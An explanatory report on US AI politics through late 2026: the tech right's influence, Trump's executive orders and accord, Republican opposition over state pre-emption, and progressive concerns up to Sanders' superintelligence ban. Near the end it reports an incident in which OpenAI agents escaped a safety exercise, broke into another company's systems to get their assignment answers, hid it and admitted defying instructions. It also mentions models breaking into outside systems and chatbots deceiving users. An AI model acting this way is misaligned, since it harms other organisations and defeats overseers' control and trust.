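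AI rules explain less about why the other two leading converts, David Sacks and Elon Musk, backed Trump. Sacks, an investor and podcast host, held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in June 2024. His written endorsement focused on the economy, the war in Ukraine, the border and the prosecutions of Trump. Musk had asked for more AI regulation than Biden did. He signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the strongest models, and in August 2024 he backed a California safety bill that Andreessen Horowitz fought. He fell out with the Democrats over federal investigations of his companies, his exclusion from a White House event on electric cars and what he calls the "woke mind virus". He endorsed Trump on July 13, 2024, just after a gunman wounded the candidate, and spent more than $250 million on the election. Horowitz told his staff that October that he would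 also give money to Kamala Harris, an old friend.

The tech right came together around taxes, crypto, mergers and culture as well as AI, and its members never fully agreed on AI. After Trump won, several of them took jobs that involved it. Sacks became the White House "czar" for AI and crypto. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior adviser on AI, and his colleague Scott Kupor went to run the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. Michael Kratsios, who had worked for the investor Peter Thiel, became Trump's science adviser. Musk ran a cost-cutting drive until May 2025. Vice President JD Vance had himself been a venture capitalist, with Thiel's backing.

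### Repeal and the Action Plan

Trump cancelled Biden's order within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American "dominance" in AI the aim of policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. He also told them to find and undo any agency actions under Biden's order that conflicted with this aim. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from frontier developers but never finalized it, so the reporting system ended before it was fully working.

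Vance announced the change to other governments at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He accused established companies of asking for safety rules that would protect their own position. He also promised that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them, a message for a different part of Trump's coalition. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

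The AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 measures, most of them meant to speed up AI development. Officials would look for regulations to remove, approve data centers faster and help American companies sell AI abroad. Under the plan, the government's standards agency would also remove misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in government the day the plan was released, and he signed the order against state AI laws in December. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) presents the December order as a continuation of the policy he had set that January.

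Parts of Biden's security programme survived. Trump's officials renamed the AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it kept its job of looking for dangers to national security. The Action Plan called for research on how to understand and control AI systems, and kept the idea of screening orders for synthetic DNA. In April 2025 the budget office retained a requirement that agencies test high-impact AI before using it. In effect, Trump's officials discarded most of Biden's work on civil rights and kept a smaller, voluntary version of his work on weapons and cyberattacks.

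### The June 2026 order

The security work became urgent again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave access only to a small group of partners. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. The White House began drafting an order on frontier models and invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it on May 21.

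Trump called off the ceremony. He told reporters that he disliked what he had read and did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead over China. He signed an order on June 2 without a ceremony.

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The decision is based on secret tests. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. Agencies had 60 days to set up this process.

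The order describes the framework as voluntary for companies, and one clause states that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order also required several federal departments to strengthen their own defences within 30 days and told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government and industry could pool what they know about software flaws.

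Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports usually described them as a review before public release. For a model like Mythos, partners may get access months before the public does, if the public ever can use it. A company that takes part would also give officials the model itself, whereas Biden's order had demanded only reports and test results. OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted a similar arrangement in August 2024, when they agreed to let Biden's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but told O'Brien that the Trump administration was having to redo something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

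It is hard to tell how much Sacks changed the order. He had left his White House post by then but still advised Trump. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks won the 30-day limit, which was shorter than others had wanted, and kept the framework voluntary when some officials were pushing to make it compulsory. He also got it limited to advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pressed for the clause against licensing. Axios adds that the version Trump cancelled had stricter requirements.

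Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22, the day after the cancelled ceremony. If that was the draft Trump refused to sign, the delay changed very little, and Sacks must have won his concessions earlier. If it was later than the one he refused, Axios could be right about the stricter version. Comparing the texts gives firmer evidence than an anonymous source who may have wanted to flatter Sacks, but it can't show what officials gave up before the draft leaked.

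### The labs ask for restraint

In September 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies called for a slowdown, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the industry to "pace the frontier". A researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned that developers "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The companies had also disclosed that some of their models had broken into outside computer systems.

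A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, so its leaders can sincerely want a limit that covers everyone. Trump's accelerationist allies instead suspected regulatory capture. The companies' behaviour supports both readings. At the end of September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns and postponed selling shares to the public, at some cost to itself. In the same week, it launched a range of more independent AI products and reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

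Some Republicans took the warnings seriously. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei had convinced him "we must slow down development" until the government could catch up, Basu reported. But on September 14 Trump wrote that the danger of AI seizing control and wiping out humanity was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) notes that he compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. The comparison gave his supporters a clear party cue, because they already regarded the investigation and impeachments as Democratic inventions.

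Two weeks later he invited the same companies to the White House. On September 29 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Musk joined Trump in signing a one-page accord. Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of its board read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, pointed out that some of the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The signatories accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Amodei called the accord "a start". Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, and credited Trump.

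The same day, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He objected that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, explains that the new term covers whatever the law already defines as AI, and that Kratsios had 60 days, until late November, to draft a definition for Congress. Because the term covers even spam filters, it also confuses the debate about AI risk, in which Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence.

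On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and asked it to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its members include Kupor, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). By mid-October the task force had adopted a charter (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

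### What binds anyone in December 2026

| Measure | What it asks of AI developers | Does it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Test models before release, guard weights, share information about risks | No |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Report very large training runs and test results | Yes, until Trump cancelled it in January 2025 |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Give officials early access to models with strong hacking abilities | No |
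| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board committees | No, though Trump called it "morally binding" |
| Renaming order, September 2026 | Nothing | No, only federal agencies |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Report incidents | No, unless a member uses powers his agency already has |

None of Trump's measures requires a private developer to test a frontier model, show it to the government or delay its release. But under existing consumer-protection law, Ferguson's commission can demand documents from companies, and it could treat a broken promise about audits as deception. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its deadline is in February 2027.

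Officials may be doing more in private than these texts require. In early December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described contacts between the government and the labs that in some ways amount to a secret regulatory regime. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA had also privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. This detail most struck interstice (2026), who reposted the article on the forum LessWrong.

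An NSA request is not a licence, so it does not plainly break the June order's clause against licensing. But a company that sells to the government and depends on its goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse. If the agency can stop a release in practice, the United States has a form of the pre-release control that Trump says he opposes, without published standards or a right of appeal. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had warned O'Brien in June that the order's vague criteria gave the NSA director enough discretion to "weaponize" the policy against companies the government was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

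### How far the tech right controls policy

The tech right has got most of what it asked for. The reporting duty Biden imposed is gone, no licensing system has replaced it, and the White House responded to the September warnings by letting companies police themselves. People from Andreessen Horowitz and Thiel's circle hold senior posts. Sacks kept his influence after he left the White House, and the May signing collapsed after he got involved.

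It's difficult to say how much Trump's technology allies influenced this, because he wanted much the same thing. Axios reports that he was not keen on the May order himself. The allies' influence is easier to judge when they disagree with him, and they often lose those disagreements. In 2025 he imposed tariffs that Musk opposed and a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled foreign workers, whom Silicon Valley hires in large numbers.

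The June order is also a partial defeat for Sacks. The administration gave the NSA a role in judging new models because Mythos alarmed officials responsible for banks and government networks. It would have had little reason to do so if it had followed Sacks in everything, though he did limit the scheme. The choice of an intelligence chief to run the Super Intelligence Force moved AI policy further towards the security agencies.

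The cabinet is also divided. According to an account in The Atlantic, summarised by Raw Story, Wiles and Bessent are open to regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick does not want the federal government to intervene. Such accounts rely on sources with an interest in how their side looks. But Wiles and Bessent both have a say in the Force's work, because it reports to Wiles and Bessent is a member. The tech right is now split too, as the head of SpaceXAI, the AI business Musk founded, has joined the calls for a slower pace.

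On this evidence, the tech right seems able to block binding rules, but only while Trump agrees. It has been less successful at keeping the security agencies away from frontier models, and events such as the Mythos announcement have moved policy against its wishes. Clayton's report in February will give Wiles and Bessent their next chance to argue for writing the accord's audits into law.

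## Why do populist and religious conservatives oppose their own party's AI policy?

Many of the Republicans who object to Trump's AI policy agree with him on immigration, trade and most other issues. Populists distrust the companies he is helping, mainly because of how those companies ran social media. Religious conservatives also worry about how AI will change people's idea of what it means to be human.

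### The populist argument

Populists don't trust the technology industry with chatbots that lonely teenagers treat as friends, because of its record with social media. They say that Facebook, Google and their rivals got children hooked on their products and played down the harm. They also remember that Twitter and Facebook limited the spread of a New York Post story about Joe Biden's son in October 2020, and suspended Trump's accounts the following January. At a Senate hearing that Josh Hawley chaired in September 2025, two parents described how their sons had killed themselves after months of talking to chatbots.

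AI would then make these companies more powerful. A chatbot usually gives one answer rather than a search engine's page of links, and its owner decides how to train it. Hawley accuses the industry's leaders of transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind. "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," he told a conference of national conservatives that September.

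Populist conservatives think their party's AI policy would hurt workers. Steve Bannon said in May 2025 that the office jobs people depend on in their twenties "are going to be eviscerated". Populists backed tariffs and tighter borders to protect American wages, but those policies do little for someone whose employer replaces her with software.

Populists believe that the federal government is shielding AI companies from regulation. Steve Bannon told his podcast audience that there were "more restrictions on starting a nail salon" than on the most dangerous technologies in history. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, called a ban on state AI laws "a subsidy to Big Tech". Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, called such a ban "a violation of state rights".

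The complaint about censorship is weaker than it was, because Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and Facebook's owner ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025. A populist can reply that companies which changed their rules when the government changed could change them back. The claim about jobs is still largely a forecast. The last step in the argument is the easiest to check, and it holds up fairly well, since none of Trump's AI measures requires a private developer to do anything.

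This argument does not depend on AI posing a risk of extinction, but some populists fear that too. Bannon signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, counts the two men among the "strange bedfellows" of the backlash against AI.

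### The religious arguments

Christians who write about AI usually begin with Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image. On this view, a person's worth does not depend on intelligence or output, so a machine that outperformed everyone would not reduce it. They worry that people will forget this and start to value each other by what software can't yet do. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution in June 2023 that put human dignity at the center of AI ethics. It called on leaders in government and industry to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" the technology with care.

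Companion chatbots raise a separate concern about family life. They are always available and need nothing in return, so a child may learn to expect the same from friends and later from a spouse. That is a reason to limit minors' access even to chatbots that never produce dangerous content.

Some believers also object to building a rival to human beings. In 2019 the Southern Baptists' policy arm published a statement whose signatories denied that technology should ever be assigned human "identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency". *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, warns that putting a man-made thing in God's place is idolatry, and that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak.

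Religious leaders have taken these ideas to Washington. In May 2025 the evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump in favour of AI that cures diseases, but against "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They did not ask him to slow AI development overall. The next month, the chairmen of six committees of the US Catholic bishops sent Congress principles for AI laws. One principle was that AI should support human judgement, not replace it.

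A populist might accept superintelligence if workers shared the profits and no company could abuse it. A Christian who thinks it wrong to create a rival to humanity would object even if engineers could guarantee that it would obey. On whether Congress or the states should regulate AI, religious conservatives sided with the states mainly because Congress had passed so little to protect children, and pre-emption threatened the protections that states had written. Genesis and Vatican teaching don't settle which level of government should write the rules.

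### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", with some exceptions, such as laws that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for it, but said in June that she had not known about the moratorium and would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

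Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill but only allows provisions that affect the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. States that wanted part of a new $500 million for broadband would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for connecting homes without fast internet.

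A state could have kept its laws by turning down its share of $500 million. But the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the bill's wording let the Commerce Department threaten the entire fund. The think tank cited a post in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, boasted that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium.

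Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was among the moratorium's Republican opponents, partly because her state had passed a law against using AI to copy musicians' voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years. It exempted laws that protected children or people's voices and likenesses, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics saw that companies could use this condition to challenge the laws the exemption was supposed to protect. Bannon campaigned against the deal, as did Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump who called the moratorium "AI amnesty".

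Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day, saying its text could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She then offered an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it. Cruz blamed outside interests for wrecking the deal, which he said Trump had liked.

Pre-emption came up again in November, when House Republican leaders looked for a way to put it into the annual defence bill. Trump publicly asked them to do it. DeSantis and Greene objected again, along with many Democrats, and the leaders gave up in early December.

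By then the White House had prepared an alternative. Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025) described a leaked draft on November 19. Trump signed the order on December 11, with Cruz and Lutnick beside him. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose their share of about $21 billion in BEAD money left over after the construction grants. Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable".

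### Fifty rulebooks

In a post quoted in Blaze Media's *Trump takes bold step to protect America's AI 'dominance'*, Trump defended overriding the states by saying that a company can't get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something". In the order, he added that conflicting rules are hardest on start-ups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that state laws sometimes regulate business beyond state borders.

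S&P Global reports that states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers, who runs a trade association for technology companies, gave an example of conflicting requirements. Some online safety laws make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. He argued that small firms may leave states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

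A developer can't easily train a separate frontier AI model for each state, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for everyone. Two Republican congressmen, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, complained that a New York law made the state a "de facto national regulator". Texans have no vote in New York, so a defender of states' rights has good reason to take this objection seriously.

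Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied at the same debate that states had acted because Congress hadn't. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He opposes even the three-year pre-emption in a proposed Frontier AI Act, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections. Courts could then deal with direct conflicts between federal and state law as they usually do.

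"Fifty rulebooks" also exaggerates how much state laws differ. Most of them extend existing rules on fraud or protect privacy, according to *New BEAD*, a post on POTs and PANs, a broadband consultant's blog. Schruers' example shows that real conflicts exist, but it supports a single federal rule. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them with one.

### What has come of the order

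In April 2026, the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado, which had required companies to prevent discrimination by AI used in lending, hiring and admissions. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because companies would have to prevent unintended differences between groups but could still discriminate in favour of "diversity". According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), this was apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order.

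States Newsroom's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that Colorado had repealed the provision by July. xAI's lawsuit may have helped, but legislators were already trying to amend the law when the company sued. That month, the Federal Trade Commission still used Colorado as its example when it proposed a policy statement on state laws that make companies alter their models' output. Noah Kenney, a consultant who commented on the proposal, described its effect as "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption".

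In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). That seems to conflict with the White House's promise to leave state laws that protect consumers and children alone. It also gives populists a good example of the federal government siding with a technology company.

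The threat to broadband money has advanced more slowly. The Commerce Department was due to list the onerous laws by March 11, but it postponed the rules on which states would lose money. In September it released plans for a small part of the $21 billion and said further guidance was not coming soon, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). Withholding the money is difficult partly because much of it belongs to Republican states. POTs and PANs lists $2.04 billion for Texas, $946 million for Hawley's Missouri and $869 million for Florida. Two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Shelley Moore Capito, introduced a bill to make the department pay out the money.

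Trump's order did not stop states from legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that state legislators, including some Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. But threats can deter legislators even if no penalty follows, especially those from the president's own party. Louisiana halted its AI bills after the White House threatened its broadband money, according to a headline reposted on longform.social. Fiefia withdrew his own bill, which would have made AI companies publish safety plans, after the White House called it unfixable. He plans to reintroduce it next session.

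### How deep the revolt goes

The 99 to 1 vote makes the revolt look bigger than it was. Cruz voted to delete his own provision once he knew he had lost, and other supporters of pre-emption did the same. Hawley and Blackburn then voted for the rest of Trump's bill. Blackburn later proposed a single federal AI standard with protections for children and artists, so she objected more to the terms of pre-emption than to the principle.

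The failure in the autumn is better evidence, because Trump had openly asked for pre-emption and his party controlled both chambers. But a defence bill normally needs Democratic votes in the Senate, so it did not take many Republican rebels to stop pre-emption. The rebels have shown that they can help block a law Trump wants, though they have not yet passed one he opposes.

They spoke more boldly in September 2026, when more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, days after Trump had called the danger a hoax (Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026). Others followed the president (Boudreaux's *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*, 2026). Saying they took the risks seriously didn't commit the first group to supporting a bill, and Basu judged agreement on federal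 regulation "almost unimaginable" that year.

Some Republicans changed position during 2026, mostly over data centers. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had encouraged data centers but ordered a moratorium on new ones while facing a close re-election race. In Michigan, Mike Rogers called for a pause in construction. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio proposed a bill on electricity rates after his Democratic opponent accused him of championing data centers, according to *Trump's adamant AI stance* (Leubsdorf, 2026). A member of the Republican National Committee also broke with Trump on the issue, according to *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (Talcott, 2026).

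Abbott, Rogers and Husted were all candidates facing voters who disliked data centers. Pausing construction doesn't make a company test its models, though Rogers wanted the pause to last while stricter guardrails were developed. The revolt therefore has broad support on power bills and child safety, where Republican voters already agree with it, and much less on catastrophic AI risk.

In March 2025, JD Vance told a conference of technology investors that he was "a proud member of both tribes", the populists and the technological optimists. He argued that cheap foreign labour had hurt both groups, because companies that can hire it have less reason to invent better machines. In his view, new technology makes workers more productive and better paid. Bannon's prediction about office jobs directly challenges this view, since an employer who can replace a worker with software doesn't need to raise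 her pay.

Roytburg reported that when the heads of the AI companies asked for safety rules in September 2026, Vance called their proposals a "Trojan horse" for regulatory capture. The phrase appeals both to populists, who hear an attack on large companies, and to the tech right, which hears an argument against regulation. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls this a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump.

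Vance can avoid choosing a side as long as no bill forces him to. A vice president votes in the Senate only to break a tie, and Democrats take control of the chamber in January 2027, so he may not have to vote on AI before the next presidential election.

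## What do progressives mean by AI risk?

Progressives usually worry first about who controls AI and what those people can do to everyone else. An employer can use it to cut or monitor staff, the police can use it to pick suspects, and a few large companies can charge the rest of the economy for access. The fear that AI itself could escape human control became prominent on the left only in 2026, when Bernie Sanders wrote it into two bills.

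### Jobs, surveillance and bargaining power

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, sees danger in AI that monitors workers as well as in AI that replaces them. Its *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025) describes systems that penalise people for taking a bathroom break or not smiling enough, and others that alert managers when someone says the word "union". Workers who know their employer is listening will find it harder to organise, and without a union they have less say over the next system their employer introduces.

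The federation wants employers to negotiate with unions before they introduce AI. If employers still cut jobs, it wants workers to get advance notice, income support and proper retraining. It also wants a person to review any automated decision about pay, discipline or dismissal, and workers to have a right to appeal. None of its eight priorities concerns extinction or loss of control over AI.

Some unions have already won terms like these. Dockworkers on both coasts have contracts that protect them against replacement by machines, according to *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by Sanders' minority staff on the Senate's labour committee (HELP). Video-game testers at ZeniMax, which Microsoft owns, got a commitment that AI would support their work without harming them. But fewer than one American worker in ten belongs to a union, so bargaining protects few people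 unless Congress makes unions easier to form.

### Where the 97 million jobs come from

Sanders' staff also estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs, roughly six in ten, within ten years. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) described the analysis as "ChatGPT-based", and the staff were open about this.

The staff took 15,638 tasks from a federal database of what people in 774 occupations do and asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether AI or machines could do each one within ten years. The possible answers were fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all. The staff combined the answers into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double. They converted that score into a share of workers displaced and multiplied the share by the number of people employed in 2023. For accountants, the share was 64%,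 or 992,214 jobs.

The estimate is less precise than it looks because the ratings are a language model's guesses about the next decade, including what robots will be able to do, and the staff don't describe checking them against real workplaces. The step from tasks to jobs is even weaker. If software takes over 64% of an accountant's tasks, her firm could dismiss 64% of its accountants, or keep them all, lower its prices and take on more clients. The total also leaves out any new jobs that AI creates.

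Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff concede that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and call the result one potential future. The result is best read as one model's estimate of what machines could do rather than a forecast of unemployment.

The remedies don't depend on the number. The staff propose a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and a rule that workers elect at least 45% of the directors of large companies. AI gave Sanders a new argument for a programme he already had. He had campaigned for those board seats in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

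### Discrimination and the right to appeal

Civil-rights groups worry about software that already makes decisions about people. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system at Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial-recognition software matched his driving-licence photo to a blurry image of the thief. Unfair treatment by hiring and lending programs can be harder to detect, because a rejected applicant rarely learns how the program treated anyone else.

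Progressives usually propose independent audits and a right to appeal to a human. Joe Biden's administration included versions of both in its guidance. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke, both Democrats, want to put them into law with their AI Civil Rights Act, which would make companies test such systems for discrimination before and after deploying them.

An auditor first has to decide what counts as fair. Suppose a court uses a program to predict which defendants will reoffend. In one group of 100 defendants, 60 will reoffend, and in another group of 100, 20 will. The program labels 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high-risk, and three-quarters of those labels are correct in each group. Yet it wrongly labels 15 of the 40 people in the first group who would not have reoffended (38%), compared with 5 of the 80 in the second (6%).

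In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined a real program called COMPAS and found a gap of this kind between Black and white defendants in Florida. The company that sold COMPAS replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. When reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect program generally can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once, so a law that requires audits has to specify which measure matters.

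### Who owns the technology

Opponents of monopoly focus on the companies that supply AI labs. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the computing power. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. In January 2025, Lina Khan's Federal Trade Commission reported that such deals can require a lab to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. A new lab may therefore have to rent computing power from a company that is backing its rival. Antitrust officials could block these deals, or try to make a company run its cloud business separately from its AI business.

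Sanders went further in June 2026, introducing a bill to take half the shares of the largest AI companies through a one-time 50% tax paid in stock. According to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026), he expects the resulting public fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Those payments would require an annual return of about 5%, which is plausible if the shares keep their value. Critics said the tax would drive companies abroad, and one called the idea "nutty".

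Both remedies could make a slowdown harder. A government that pays its citizens out of AI profits has a reason to let the companies grow. If antitrust officials create more competitors, each lab will have less freedom to pause. Rivals that agree to pause together could also be breaking antitrust law.

### From data centers to superintelligence

In February 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI had begun "the most profound technological revolution in world history", according to the Congressional Record (2026). A month later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a bill to stop construction of AI data centers. The bill's warnings include both forecasts of lost jobs and a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping people out.

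The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the building or upgrading of any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, if they have the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that meet a long list of conditions:

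- Federal officials must approve AI products before release, to make sure they don't threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers must share in the economic gains, and the government must have policies to prevent job losses.
- New data centers must not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and must create union jobs.
- Affected communities must be able to reject a data center.

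The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to any country without comparable laws, which would probably cut off most American allies as well as China.

Almost everyone on the left could find their own concern in that list. A Republican who feared extinction would have to vote for union contracts and climate rules to act on that fear. Stopping construction is also an indirect way to control frontier AI, since companies could keep training models in the data centers they already have.

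By September, Sanders was focusing on the models themselves. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident he cited, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

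On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The full text, released on September 23, used a narrower definition. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, so a system that only matched human performance would escape the permanent ban. The text would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

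A temporary pause would reach much further, applying immediately to work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the level at which Biden's order required reports. GPT-4, released in 2023, is estimated to have used about twice the pause's threshold. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

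Developers would also have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This matters because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. Casar said the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people, change their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. The ban could cover existing chatbots if read strictly, because they sometimes deceive users.

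People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a court case that would force the company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, still considered it unlikely to pass. This bill and the data-center bill will both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce them.

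### What Democrats disagree about

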